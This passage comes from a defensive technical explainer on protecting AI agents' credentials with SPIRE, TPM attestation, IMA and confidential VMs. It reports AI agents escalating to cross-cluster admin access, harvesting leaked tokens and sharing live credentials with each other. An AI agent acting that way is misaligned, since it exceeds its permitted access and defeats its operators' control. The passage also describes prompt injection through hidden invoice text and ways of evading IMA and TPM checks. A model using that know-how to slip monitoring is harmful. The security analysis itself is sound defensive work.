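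The ban stops attackers who rely on careless configuration, but stopping one who has Copy Fail or CVE-2026-53362 requires a patched kernel. Smith reminds administrators that they must also restart the machine after installing the update, because the old kernel stays in memory until they do.

For machines that cannot be restarted immediately, Red Hat suggested switching off unprivileged user namespaces, a Linux feature that lets ordinary users create isolated environments. This makes the known attack on CVE-2026-53362 much harder to carry out, though the flaw remains. But some application sandboxes depend on the same feature, so if a company uses one to confine its AI agents, switching the feature off could remove that protection.

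### A small virtual machine for each AI agent

Each AI agent can instead have its own kernel inside a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and uses little memory. If the research AI agent's commands exploit a flaw in that kernel, the attacker becomes root in a virtual machine that contains only that agent. OpenAI adopted this arrangement after the July incident and now requires high-risk model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

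How well separate virtual machines protect SPIFFE identities depends on where the node agent runs. If each virtual machine has its own node agent, authorised only for the AI agent beside it, an attacker with root there gets one identity. If a single node agent on the host serves all the virtual machines, its cache holds every AI agent's keys, and an attacker who reaches the host gets them all. The first arrangement takes more work because every virtual machine has to join SPIRE as a node, which is a burden when an AI agent runs for less than a minute.

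The separation between virtual machines can fail as well. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes CVE-2026-99999, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code that became public in October. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai demonstrated it on live sandboxes run by the cloud company Vercel, which runs each customer's code in a microVM. Each packet sent from a microVM could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory. That is the length of a private key for the elliptic curve most widely used in certificates, although an attacker would still have to find the key among the other leaked data.

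Yibelo also took full control of a host, but only on his own machines. Vercel said that no report had shown anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and there was no sign that criminals had used the flaw. The flaw was in the host's kernel, which all the microVMs on a machine depend on for their network connections, even though each has its own kernel.

A microVM is still considerably safer than a container. Code in a container can call most of the host kernel's functions directly, while code in a microVM reaches the host only through a few virtual devices, so an attacker has less to exploit. But a microVM does not protect against the host operator.

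### Short lifetimes and eviction

Short credential lifetimes work well against a thief who copies a key and then loses access to the node, but they do much less against an attacker who stays. Suppose the operator notices the compromise after a time *D* and immediately evicts the node agent. The attacker can request a fresh certificate just before the eviction, so the access lasts up to *D* + *L*, where *L* is the certificate's lifetime. If detection takes a day, a one-hour lifetime gives the attacker up to 25 hours, and cutting the lifetime to five minutes reduces this by only 55 minutes. But a company that uses 36-hour certificates to survive SPIRE server outages gives the same attacker up to 60 hours.

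Attackers can also do a lot before the first certificate expires. At Hugging Face, the AI agents went from running code in one pod to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A SPIRE node agent with default settings would have renewed each certificate about 25 times in that period and given the attacker every new one.

When an operator evicts a node agent, the SPIRE server deletes its record of the agent and stops signing credentials for it. But the compromised machine's AWS identity document is still genuine, so the machine may be able to use it to rejoin. SPIRE has a separate command that bans the agent and prevents this. The operator should use it, or shut the machine down, after saving any evidence investigators will need.

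Certificates already issued remain valid after an eviction. The ledger can stop a thief from using the payments certificate by refusing `/ai/payments` until the last of those certificates has expired, but this also halts legitimate payments from every other node. The node needs rebuilding from a trusted image, because an attacker with root may have altered anything on it. OpenAI reimaged the nodes it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

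### Key-bound tokens and anomaly detection

Key-bound tokens, such as the WIT-SVID, protect against theft that happens away from the node. In the July incident, the AI agents found 14 valid Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared live credentials with each other on an improvised message board. If these credentials had been key-bound, copies posted without their keys would have been useless.

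Key-bound tokens protect against network attackers and anyone who reads the logs, but not against a privileged local attacker, who can also access the private key.

Anomaly detection can shorten *D*, which usually contributes far more to the attacker's total time than *L*, but it prevents nothing by itself. The evidence has to come from outside the node, because an attacker with root can edit the node's own logs, and a forged request looks normal in them anyway. The ledger could report a payments certificate arriving from an unfamiliar address. The SPIRE server could report a node agent that suddenly requests JWT-SVIDs for services it has never used. OpenAI's response on 19 July began with a similar alert, after a monitoring tool detected unusual calls to identity services.

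On 5 July, two weeks before that alert, OpenAI's staff noticed strange activity in Artifactory and opened a security incident. They rebuilt the server, but within three days AI agents were using the new one to reach the internet. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", Axios reported.

Detection is also harder for AI agents than for conventional services. A nightly backup job makes nearly the same calls every night, so a deviation stands out. The research AI agent may contact a hundred new websites on Monday and none on Tuesday, and both can be normal. The payments AI agent is easier to watch because the company can say in advance which services it should call and roughly how many invoices it should pay in a week.

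## Trusted platform modules: machine identity, boot state and running software

Suppose the company moves its two dedicated payments nodes out of AWS and onto servers in its own building. AWS can no longer confirm these machines' identity, so the SPIRE server needs another way to identify them. Each machine has a TPM, which can identify the machine and record which software it started. Setting up the TPM for identification does not automatically set up the software record.

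### Keys and registers

A TPM is a small security processor with its own memory, random number generator and keys. The main processor can send it commands but cannot read its private memory, so a root user can have the TPM use a key but cannot extract it. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, and others run in an isolated part of the main processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the TPM specification. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page dates the current version to March 2026.

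Three kinds of key matter for attestation:

- The endorsement key identifies the chip. Every TPM has one from the factory, and the manufacturer usually issues a certificate for it. Costello, in *Anchoring trust in silicon*, explains that for privacy reasons it rarely signs anything. Its main use is to decrypt messages that only this chip should be able to open.
- The TPM creates an attestation key on request and uses it to sign statements about its own contents. Root can request such a statement but cannot dictate it. Genuine statements begin with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not use this key to sign outside data that begins with the same marker.
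- The device identity key proves which machine is calling, much as the key behind an ordinary certificate does.

A TPM also has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each large enough for one hash, in which software records what the machine runs. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means giving the TPM a measurement to combine with the existing value:

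new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The registers that record the boot return to their starting value only when the machine restarts.

### A three-step boot

When a machine boots, each stage measures the next one before starting it. Suppose the firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the kernel, and the kernel measures a start-up file. Real hashes are too long for a worked example, so this one uses a toy version of H that multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0.

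| What the machine measures | Normal measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with an altered kernel | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 873 | 645 | 874 | 646 |
| Start-up file | 256 | 251 | 256 | 282 |

In the normal boot, the second step gives 31 × 412 + 873 = 13,645, so the register holds 645. The third gives 31 × 645 + 256 = 20,251, so the register ends at 251. With the altered kernel, it ends at 282, although the start-up file is the same.

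The altered kernel cannot remove its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran. But the kernel makes the third measurement, so it can submit a false value for the start-up file. If it submitted 225 instead of 256, the toy register would end at 31 × 646 + 225 = 20,251, which reduces to 251 again, and the boot would look normal. SHA-256 prevents this forgery because nobody knows a feasible way to find a measurement that produces a chosen result.

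A final value of 282 does not show which component changed, so the software also keeps an event log of the individual measurements. The log needs no protection of its own, because anyone checking it can repeat the calculation, and if an entry has been edited, the result won't match the register. The Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024) explains that in practice different stages use different registers, so a change in one doesn't affect the others.

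Matching the log to the register shows that the log is unaltered, but not that its entries were accurate when recorded. Keylime is an open-source system that checks TPM evidence, and its *Attestation Security* documentation points out that the firmware and bootloader must accurately report what they load. Nothing measures the first code that runs, so all later measurements depend on it.

### Quotes and sealing

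A remote verifier needs to know that the register values came from a real TPM and are current. It obtains a signed report called a quote:

1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using its attestation key.
3. The machine returns this quote and the event log.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recalculates the registers from the log, and compares each measurement with a list of approved values.

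The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing a quote recorded while the machine was clean. *TPM-Attest* (Gedela and Yaswanth, 2026), a system for detecting cheats in online games, makes each nonce expire after 30 seconds and deletes it once the server has checked the reply.

Checking the individual measurements is stricter than relying on Secure Boot, a firmware feature that starts only signed bootloaders. The Keylime project warns that an attacker can substitute an old bootloader that has a known flaw but still carries a valid signature. A verifier with an up-to-date list of approved hashes would reject that bootloader. The company has to update the list whenever it installs a new bootloader or kernel.

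Sealing uses the registers without a remote verifier. The TPM encrypts a secret, such as the key to the server's disk, and later releases it only if chosen registers hold the required values. If someone boots the server from a USB stick, the register values differ and the disk stays locked. A legitimate kernel update also changes these values, so an administrator has to prepare the seal for the new ones first.

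Sealing does little against an attacker who gains root after a clean boot. The disk key is already in main memory, where root can read it. The boot registers also haven't changed, so the attacker may be able to make the TPM release the key again. Start-up software can prevent a second release by extending one of those registers as soon as it has the key.

### A certificate for the machine

An endorsement key's certificate identifies a TPM, but not the computer that contains it. A device identity certificate, or DevID, identifies the computer. It follows the IEEE 802.1AR standard, and the Trusted Computing Group compares it to a cryptographic version of a machine's serial number plate. The manufacturer can install an initial DevID that is meant to last for the device's lifetime. The owner can add a local DevID with a name from its own records, such as `payments-host-1`.

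SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key* describes the choice between using the endorsement key alone and adding a local DevID. Using the endorsement key alone requires no preparation on each machine, but the only name available is the chip's own. With a DevID, the company must issue and install a certificate on every server, but it can choose, replace or revoke the name without involving the TPM's manufacturer. SPIRE's built-in `tpm_devid` plugin uses DevID certificates. A separate community plugin, documented in pkg.go.dev's *spire tpm plugin*, identifies machines by their endorsement keys.

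To set up `payments-host-1`, the company has the server's TPM create a key pair and then signs a certificate for the public key. The TPM encrypts the private key so that only that TPM can decrypt it, and the server keeps the encrypted copy on disk. When the node agent needs a signature, it loads the encrypted key into the TPM, which decrypts it and signs internally.

### Joining SPIRE with a TPM

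The server poses two challenges, which Juneja, in *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy*, calls proof of possession and proof of residency. The first shows that the node can use the private key for its device certificate. The second shows that this key is in a genuine TPM. SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity* explains the cryptography for a commercial product, and SPIFFE's list of functions for SPIRE's own plugin covers the same checks. For `payments-host-1` they work like this:

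1. The node agent loads the device identity key into the TPM and has the TPM create a new attestation key.
2. The TPM uses the attestation key to sign a statement that the device identity key is in the same TPM.
3. The node agent sends the SPIRE server this statement, the public keys, and the certificates for the device and the endorsement key.
4. The server checks that the company's authority signed the device certificate and that a TPM manufacturer it trusts signed the other.
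5. The server sends a nonce for the device identity key to sign. It also encrypts a random secret so that only this endorsement key can open it, and ties the package to the attestation key.
6. The TPM signs the nonce. It decrypts the secret, but releases it only if that attestation key is present in the same TPM.
7. The node agent returns the signature and the secret. If both are right, the server issues the node's SVID.

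The encrypted secret proves that the attestation key is in the genuine TPM, because only that TPM can decrypt the secret, and it does so only if it holds the attestation key. The server can therefore trust that key's statement about the device identity key. Without this check, software could create its own "attestation key" and sign any statement in step 2. The signed nonce alone would not be enough either, because an attacker could sign it with an ordinary private key stored in a file.

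### Whether SPIRE checks the boot

None of these steps uses a platform configuration register. SPIFFE's list includes functions for the device certificate, the statement about the key and the encrypted secret, but none for a quote. The server settings in Juneja's example are two file paths, one for the authority that signs device certificates and one for the TPM manufacturers' authorities, with no setting for approved boot measurements. Judging by its public interface, the standard plugin checks which machine is joining but not what it booted, so a payments server with a malicious kernel could join as easily as a clean one.

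A company could truthfully tell an auditor that it uses TPM attestation for every node without ever having requested a TPM quote. The auditor could easily be misled, because many people take "TPM attestation" to mean that somebody has checked the software.

An operator can partially check the boot state through the node agent's TPM plugin, which, according to SPIFFE, accepts a password for the device identity key. The operator could seal that password to the boot registers, so that a start-up script can supply it only after an approved boot. This would keep a machine with an altered kernel from joining, though root could still read the password after a clean boot. The IETF draft *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* goes further, with a profile that would require hardware-backed evidence of the integrity and location of the program that manages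 workload identities on each host (in SPIRE, the node agent).

### Stolen credentials and fake nodes

The TPM solves the first-secret problem for the company's own hardware. A join token or an ordinary certificate file works on any machine that has a copy, but if a thief copies the device certificate and the encrypted key file from `payments-host-1` to a laptop, the laptop's TPM cannot decrypt the key. A program that imitates a TPM also fails, because no manufacturer has signed a certificate for its endorsement key. SPIRL says its product accepts a software TPM only if the operator has explicitly approved that TPM's key or certificate authority.

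This protection covers only joining. The SVID that the node agent receives in step 7 has its own private key, which is normally stored outside the TPM, so a thief can still copy that key and use it elsewhere.

An attacker with root on `payments-host-1` can run the whole joining procedure without copying anything, because the device key's file, any passwords for it and access to the TPM are all on the node. The TPM will answer correctly because it is the right TPM in the right machine. The attacker can also relay the TPM's answers to a program on another machine.

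A TPM cannot identify which program sent it a command. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using SELinux to restrict the relevant TPM functions to one trusted program, and the machine measures the SELinux policy at boot. This stops attackers, even those running as root, as long as SELinux still confines them. But the design assumes that nobody modifies the kernel after boot, and the paper excludes attacks that exploit kernel flaws.

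Adding a TPM also leaves workload attestation unchanged. Cofide's *Attestation*, the documentation for another product based on SPIRE, describes TPM checks for nodes, but the product's workload plugins still query the local runtime to collect selectors. Someone with root access can therefore forge selectors whether or not the machine has a TPM.

### Measuring programs after boot

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records programs that start after boot, which the boot registers do not cover. When the machine loads a program or shared library to run it, IMA hashes the file, adds an entry to a log and extends register 10 with the measurement. The log's first entry is a hash of the boot registers, which links the log to the preceding boot.

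IMA makes the entry before the program runs. A malicious program that later gains root can delete its entry from the log file, but it cannot remove the measurement from the register, so the log and register no longer match. Root can rewrite the node's ordinary logs without leaving such a mismatch.

A system outside the machine still has to check the evidence. Keylime, which belongs to the same foundation as SPIFFE, does this with a program on each node (also called an agent), a registrar that records each node's TPM keys, and a verifier. At regular intervals, the verifier obtains a new quote and the IMA log, and compares the log with the operator's list of approved files. If it finds a file that is not on the list, it sends a revocation notice to the systems that rely on the node.

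*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports response times for Keylime on rented physical servers that communicated over encrypted connections. Keylime detected a violation from the evidence in under one second. After about three seconds, the other servers had reset their connections to the compromised machine and shut it out of the network.

A notice from Keylime doesn't cancel an SVID. The company would have to connect the two systems, for example with a script that bans the node agent when its node fails a check. Even then, certificates already issued would stay valid for up to an hour by default, so shorter lifetimes are worthwhile when detection takes only seconds. The company could also send the notice straight to the ledger, which could refuse connections from the affected server at once.

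### Attacks that leave no entry in the log

Gedela and Yaswanth tested a TPM with IMA on a desktop computer running Ubuntu, against an attacker with root access. They ran 100 sessions of each of five attacks: replacing a program file, shortening the log, duplicating log entries, replaying an old quote and substituting a software TPM. The server rejected all 500 sessions. The design should catch these attacks, so the result shows that the checks worked as intended but doesn't measure how many real attacks they would stop.

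In a second test, they attacked a small game. The system blocked four attacks on files, the protocol or the TPM, but two attacks on memory succeeded. In one, the researchers used a debugger to write into the running game. In the other, they placed machine code in memory that did not come from any file. IMA measures files as the machine loads them and doesn't check memory afterwards, so neither attack created an entry. An attacker with root could use a debugger in the same way against the payments AI agent, and every later quote would look normal.

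Nicholas Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, reported further gaps to Linux developers in February 2025 after experiments with Keylime:

- IMA normally records an unchanged file only once between restarts. Operators often tell Keylime to ignore certain directories. If an attacker runs a program in an ignored directory and then moves it elsewhere on the same file system, it can run there without a new entry.
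- If an administrator updates a program with a known flaw, the old version may still be on the disk. Its hash is already in the log, so running it again adds nothing.
- When someone passes a script to an interpreter, as in `python task.py`, IMA may record only the interpreter.

Linux has since added a way for an interpreter to request a kernel check of a script before running it, which also lets IMA measure the script. This works only with interpreters whose developers have added the request.

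The operator's settings can open other gaps. The sample policy in Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, an older version of its guide, excludes tmpfs, a file system that exists only in memory, from IMA's measurements. Under that policy, an attacker could save a program there and run it without creating an entry. Sasaki and colleagues summarise experiments in which Ruffin and colleagues found five ways to evade IMA-based detection and showed that unexpected operating system updates cause false alarms. Automatically generated policies reduce both problems but still depend on constant monitoring.

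An attacker who controls the kernel does not need these gaps. IMA is part of the kernel, so the attacker can switch off measurement and then run anything while the TPM keeps signing a register that matches the log. Keylime's threat model assumes that the attacker fully controls the node's files and memory, but not the components that produce the evidence. Researchers have extended IMA in several ways, but *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that these versions still depend on a correct kernel.

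The method is most likely to catch a kernel exploit before the exploit succeeds. If the attacker has to run an unapproved program from disk to attack the kernel, IMA measures that program while the kernel is still intact. The measurement stays in the register, so the next check fails. An exploit that arrives as a script or runs inside an existing process may leave no such measurement.

### The delay between check and use

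A quote shows a machine's state only at the moment the TPM produced it. If Keylime checks a server every ten seconds and takes three more to cut it off, an attacker has up to 13 seconds to act, and a payment request takes less than a second. In Gedela and Yaswanth's system, the first check took 15 seconds with a log of about 8,000 entries, and most of that time went to reading and hashing the log. Repeat checks took three seconds, and producing the quote on the TPM took about two of those.

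The ledger could require a new check before each large payment, which would delay the payment by those three seconds. The check would catch an unapproved program that started after the last routine check, but not a change that the attacker makes between the quote and the payment, or one that IMA never records.

Sasaki and colleagues shorten the gap differently. Their trusted program hashes an application's code again when the application calls a protected component, instead of relying on a hash taken when the application started. The evidence is then closer in time to the action it is meant to support, but it still relies on an intact kernel.

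An attacker with root can also stop Keylime's program from answering, which leaves the verifier with no evidence that anything is wrong. The company therefore has to treat a long enough silence as a failure, so a network fault can look like an attack and stop the payments.

### What a measurement says about an AI agent

For conventional software, a list of approved hashes is a reasonable description of what should happen on a machine. The same list describes an AI agent much less well, because a large part of what determines its behaviour is not in any file on the node. For the payments AI agent, IMA could record the following:

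| What shapes the AI agent's behaviour | Where it is | What IMA can record |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter and libraries | Files on the node | Their hashes as they load |
| The AI agent's own scripts | Files on the node | Their hashes, if the policy and the interpreter support it |
| Standing instructions | A file, or a remote configuration service | A hash of the file, if the policy covers it, but nothing from the remote service |
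| Invoices and earlier messages | Memory | Nothing |
| Model weights, the numbers that determine a language model's output | Usually another company's servers | Nothing |

The company can detect changes to the standing instructions by storing the prompt in a file and having IMA measure it. An edit that removes the £10,000 payment limit then changes the hash, and the next check fails. The 2019 bare-metal study used a policy that measured every file read by the root user, so IMA can cover data as well as programs. Such a policy produces a much longer log, and someone has to approve each legitimate change.

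An invoice is different because it has no approved value. The company could hash each invoice, but every one is new, so an unfamiliar hash would not indicate a problem. The hashes therefore could not be used to decide whether the ledger should accept the payment, though a record of them might later help investigators establish which invoice contained the injected instruction.

If a company uses a model on a provider's servers, the TPM in the company's node cannot attest the model's weights. The TPM can sign statements only about its own machine, and the model's reply arrives there as ordinary network data. The provider would have to attest its own servers and publish values for the company to compare. If the company runs the model itself, it can hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash of the approved model. Hashing 100 gigabytes at two gigabytes per second takes 50 seconds,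 which is tolerable at start-up. A match would show that the company is running the model it approved, but not how that model will respond to instructions hidden in white text in a supplier's invoice. A prompt injection can therefore still succeed on a node that passes every check.

The research AI agent poses the opposite problem. Its normal work can fail the checks, because it installs packages and compiles programs whose hashes nobody could have approved in advance. With a strict list, Keylime raises an alarm each time. If the operator excludes the AI agent's working directory from the checks, an attacker can use that directory too, and Wang's experiments suggest that programs moved out of it may go undetected until the next restart.

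Standard IMA also keeps one log for the whole kernel, so an unapproved program in one pod makes the whole node fail attestation. On a shared node, the research AI agent's routine work could cut off the payments AI agent. *PDRIMA* cites researchers who have built versions with separate logs and registers for containers. Dedicated payments nodes avoid the problem with standard IMA because they run a short, stable set of programs, which also makes a list of approved hashes most practical there.

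### Attacks on the TPM itself

All of this assumes that the TPM keeps its keys secret and records measurements correctly. A TPM on a separate chip exchanges data with the processor over wires on the motherboard. Unless the software encrypts that data, someone with physical access can probe the wires and read it, including, for example, a disk key that the TPM has just unsealed. An attacker who controls the wires may also be able to reset the TPM while the computer is running and send it the measurements of a clean boot. The Trusted Computing Group says that a TPM inside the main processor can reduce the risk from probing, but such a TPM depends on the processor to keep its secrets separate. A dedicated chip can have better defences against someone who opens it up.

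Researchers have also broken TPMs without touching those wires:

- In 2017 they disclosed ROCA, a flaw in Infineon's software that made some RSA private keys feasible to calculate from the public keys. Firmware updates corrected it, but owners had to replace any weak keys that their TPMs had already generated.
- In 2019 the TPM-FAIL attack recovered private keys from Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics chip by timing how long signatures took. Both companies issued fixes.
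- In 2023 the faulTPM attack extracted the secrets of firmware TPMs in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors by disturbing their supply voltage. It requires physical access. The weakness is in the hardware, so a machine with one of these processors is a poor choice where strangers can open the case.

An attacker who extracts a TPM's keys can impersonate the machine from anywhere and sign quotes with any register values. The SPIRE server would receive correct answers to both of its challenges. The company can reduce this risk by accepting only TPM models it trusts. SPIRL's product makes this easier because it reads the manufacturer, model and firmware version from the endorsement key's certificate when these are present. But the manufacturer signs that certificate once, usually at the factory, so the version in it does not show whether anyone has since installed a security update.

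## Confidential virtual machines: removing the host administrator from the trusted parties

Suppose the company gives up its own servers and goes back to renting virtual machines. The cloud provider's administrators control the hypervisor, so they can copy the private key for `/ai/payments` out of an ordinary virtual machine's memory. A confidential virtual machine is designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and signs a report of what the machine loaded at launch. The SPIRE server can require this report before it issues a credential. The two main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). In both, the protected virtual machine is called the guest, and the hypervisor and physical machine are called the host.

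### How the processor protects a guest

SEV-SNP depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a small, separate processor on the same chip. It runs its own firmware, and the hypervisor cannot read its internal state. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the Secure Processor generates a new encryption key for each guest and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the processor and the memory chips. The controller encrypts the guest's data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so a host administrator who dumps the guest's memory gets only ciphertext. When the guest pauses, the processor also encrypts the contents of the guest's registers, which may include part of a key.

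With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still move ciphertext around. It decides which physical memory holds each guest page, so it could restore an old copy of a page from before the payments AI agent recorded an invoice as paid. SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which records which guest owns each physical page and the address where that guest expects to find it. The processor checks memory accesses against the table, blocks the hypervisor from writing to the guest's private pages, and raises a fault in the guest if the hypervisor has remapped one.

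The host can still shut the guest down or starve it of processor time. It also carries the guest's network and disk traffic, so the guest has to encrypt that traffic itself. The host can observe when the guest requests a service and how long operations take. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* discusses a research tool that lets a host trace which parts of memory a TDX guest uses. AMD considers such side channels outside SEV-SNP's threat model and advises developers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

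In TDX, an Intel-signed software module manages the guests and runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. Asad and colleagues write that the competing designs differ mostly in naming and firmware details. But attestation differs, because TDX has four registers that guest software can extend after launch, much like a TPM's, whereas SEV-SNP measures only what the host loads at launch.

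### From launch measurement to SVID

The SPIRE server has to establish which image the guest started from and which public key belongs to that guest. The Secure Processor calculates a digest of the image as the host loads it, one page at a time:

new digest = H(old digest ‖ H(page contents) ‖ address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

H is SHA-384, which is in the same family as SHA-256 but produces a longer digest. Changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final digest. The pages typically contain the firmware, the kernel, a small start-up file system, the kernel's command line and the processor's initial state. They don't include programs that the guest later reads from disk. The company can cover those programs by putting a hash of the whole disk image on the command line and having the kernel check every block against it.

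With a suitable SPIRE plugin, the payments AI agent could get its identity like this:

1. The company builds an image that contains the node agent and the payments AI agent, and calculates the expected digest.
2. The host loads the image, the Secure Processor measures it, and the guest starts.
3. The node agent generates a key pair inside the guest. The private key stays in encrypted memory.
4. The SPIRE server sends a nonce. The node agent hashes the nonce together with its public key and asks the Secure Processor for a report containing that hash. The host cannot read or alter this request.
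5. The Secure Processor adds the launch digest, the firmware versions and the guest's settings. It signs the report with a key derived from a secret that AMD fuses into each chip.
6. The server traces the signature back to AMD's root certificate. It then checks that the digest and the hash are correct, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is recent enough.
7. The server issues the node agent's SVID. The node agent generates another key pair for `/ai/payments`, obtains a certificate for it and gives both to the payments AI agent over the local socket.

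If the host alters the image, the digest will not match. If it substitutes its own public key, the hash will not match, and if it replays an old report, the nonce will not match. The host can read the certificates in transit but cannot use them without the private keys.

The ledger needs no changes to accept the resulting certificate. An IETF Internet-Draft (2026) describes the same pattern and assumes that existing services will keep working if a workload receives the kind of credential they expect after attestation.

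The digest identifies an image, so the host can start ten copies of the payments image and all of them will pass. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an AI agent's running copies without tying them to hardware. The procedure above partly solves this, because each copy generates its own key and the server can count the keys and refuse any above a set limit. It does not verify how the agent behaves. Otsuka and colleagues describe a workload credential as authenticating "the container and not the content", which is still true when hardware has measured the container.

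A report also shows only how the guest started. An attacker who later gains root in the guest can request a new report, and it will contain the same approved digest.

### Where the node agent runs

Whether the encryption protects a workload's identity depends on whether the node agent runs inside or outside the confidential virtual machine. The table assumes that the hardware protection works and that each node agent receives only the entries it needs.

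| Node agent's location | Can host root obtain another workload's identity? | Can guest root? |
|---|---|---|
| On the host | Yes, every identity the node agent serves | Only identities that belong to the same guest |
| In a guest shared by several workloads | No | Yes, every identity in that guest |
| In a guest with one AI agent | No | No, only that AI agent's own identity |

A node agent on the host keeps its private keys outside the guests' encrypted memory, so host root can steal them as on any ordinary node. Guest root is more limited because the agent can give each guest a separate connection and refuse to serve other guests' identities over it. However, the agent cannot see which process inside the guest is calling.

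Sharing a guest is the easiest arrangement for a company that already uses Kubernetes, because a whole Kubernetes node can be a confidential virtual machine. Both AI agents then run as pods under one encrypted kernel. This keeps the provider's administrators out, but if the research agent runs a kernel exploit, the attacker can forge a container record, as Unit 42 did, and receive the payments SVID. The encryption doesn't protect against an attacker already inside the guest, or against a Kubernetes administrator who can start a privileged pod on the node.

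The company should therefore run the payments AI agent in a separate guest with its own node agent. The payments entry's parent alias should require the launch digest of the payments image. Otherwise, the research guest may also qualify for the payments entry, which would defeat the purpose of separating the guests.

With that arrangement, an attacker who gains root in the research guest gets only the `/ai/research` identity. If the attacker then escapes to the host, they find only ciphertext in the payments guest's memory because that guest is confidential. In an ordinary microVM, they could read the payments key. The research AI agent can run in an ordinary virtual machine if the company accepts that the provider, or an attacker who reaches the host, could read its work and take its identity.

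### Virtual TPMs and theft from inside the guest

The private key is still in memory that the guest's own kernel can read. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker uses a memory flaw in a program to read its TLS key, copies the attestation report that the program publishes for clients to check, and sets up an impostor elsewhere with both. Clients accept the impostor because the report is genuine and matches the key.

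Kolga of Google and Albers of Fr0ntierX propose keeping the key in a virtual TPM, a program that behaves like a TPM. SEV-SNP divides a guest into four privilege levels. The virtual TPM runs at the highest level, inside a small module called an SVSM (Secure VM Service Module), and the guest's kernel runs at a lower one. The processor prevents the kernel from reading the module's memory. A program receives a handle for requesting signatures, but never the key itself. Google offers this in preview on its SEV-SNP machines.

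Guest root can still use the handle to sign anything, so this measure mainly helps against a thief using the key elsewhere or later. Kolga and Albers acknowledge this limit and suggest monitoring the guest and revoking its access when something looks wrong.

A virtual TPM could also hold the registers that IMA needs to record programs after launch, but because it is software, its security depends on where it runs. If the hypervisor runs it, the host administrator can read its keys and forge its registers, so the company must still trust that administrator. If it runs in the SVSM, it is part of the measured image. Support varies by product. According to Google Cloud's *Access vTPMs and attestation information in Confidential GKE Nodes*, workloads on Google's Kubernetes service can reach a virtual TPM only on nodes that use AMD SEV, not on SEV-SNP or TDX nodes. SEV is older than SEV-SNP and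 lacks its protection against remapped memory.

### SPIFFE support for confidential guests

Existing work on connecting SPIRE to confidential guests includes a proposal, a modified copy of SPIRE and a separately maintained plugin, so a company that adopts any of these should expect to do some of the maintenance itself.

ControlPlane (2023), a security consultancy, extended SPIRE's AWS plugin to read the SEV-SNP launch measurement and record it as a node selector. An administrator could then require both the `pool` tag and the correct image. The code is in a fork, a separate copy of SPIRE that the operator has to build. *RFC*, a proposal in SPIRE's issue tracker, describes the workflow, threat model and chain of trust for a dedicated SEV-SNP plugin.

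Such a plugin would also have to deal with differences between clouds. *Interoperable node integrity verification for confidential machines based on AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) notes that attestation protocols vary widely between providers, and uses SPIFFE to hide the variation. The node attestation plugin handles each provider's evidence, so the ledger receives the same kind of certificate whichever provider is used.

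Enclaver's *spire-nitro-enclave-plugin* is for Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that AWS customers can start from within their own instances. The enclave does the node agent's job itself, so it is both the node and the workload, and its identity comes from a hash of its image. This resembles the arrangement with one AI agent per guest. An enclave protects the payments key from the company's administrators, but the company must still trust AWS, whose hypervisor enforces the isolation.

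The Confidential Computing Consortium (2025), the industry group behind this technology, mentioned "ease of use gaps" in the common tools when it set up a working group on trustworthy workload identity. It also said that the wider ecosystem did not fully recognise what attestation could offer.

### Language models on GPUs

If the company runs its own language model, the model will probably need a graphics processor (GPU), and every invoice the payments AI agent reads will pass through that GPU. The encryption of the guest's memory does not cover the GPU because it is a separate device. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU signs a report with its own key, software in the guest checks the report, and the guest and GPU then exchange encrypted data.

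The SPIRE server could require evidence from both the main processor and the GPU before it issues an SVID. The GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the server relies on the measured software in the guest to confirm that this guest is using that GPU. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) exploited this dependence in *TEE.fail*. After learning to forge TDX reports, they presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and passed Nvidia's checks while running a language model interface with no protection. GPU attestation therefore cannot compensate for a forged report from the main processor.

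A company can also leave the model unprotected and control its output. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a design in which the model runs on an untrusted GPU and passes its raw scores for each possible next word to a program in an encrypted guest. The program removes any choice that would lead to a forbidden action. The host could read the prompts but not switch off the filter. The design also gives each AI agent an SVID and ties the tokens that authorise its actions to the guest's measurement, so that a compromised host cannot reuse them.

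### Attacks by the host's software

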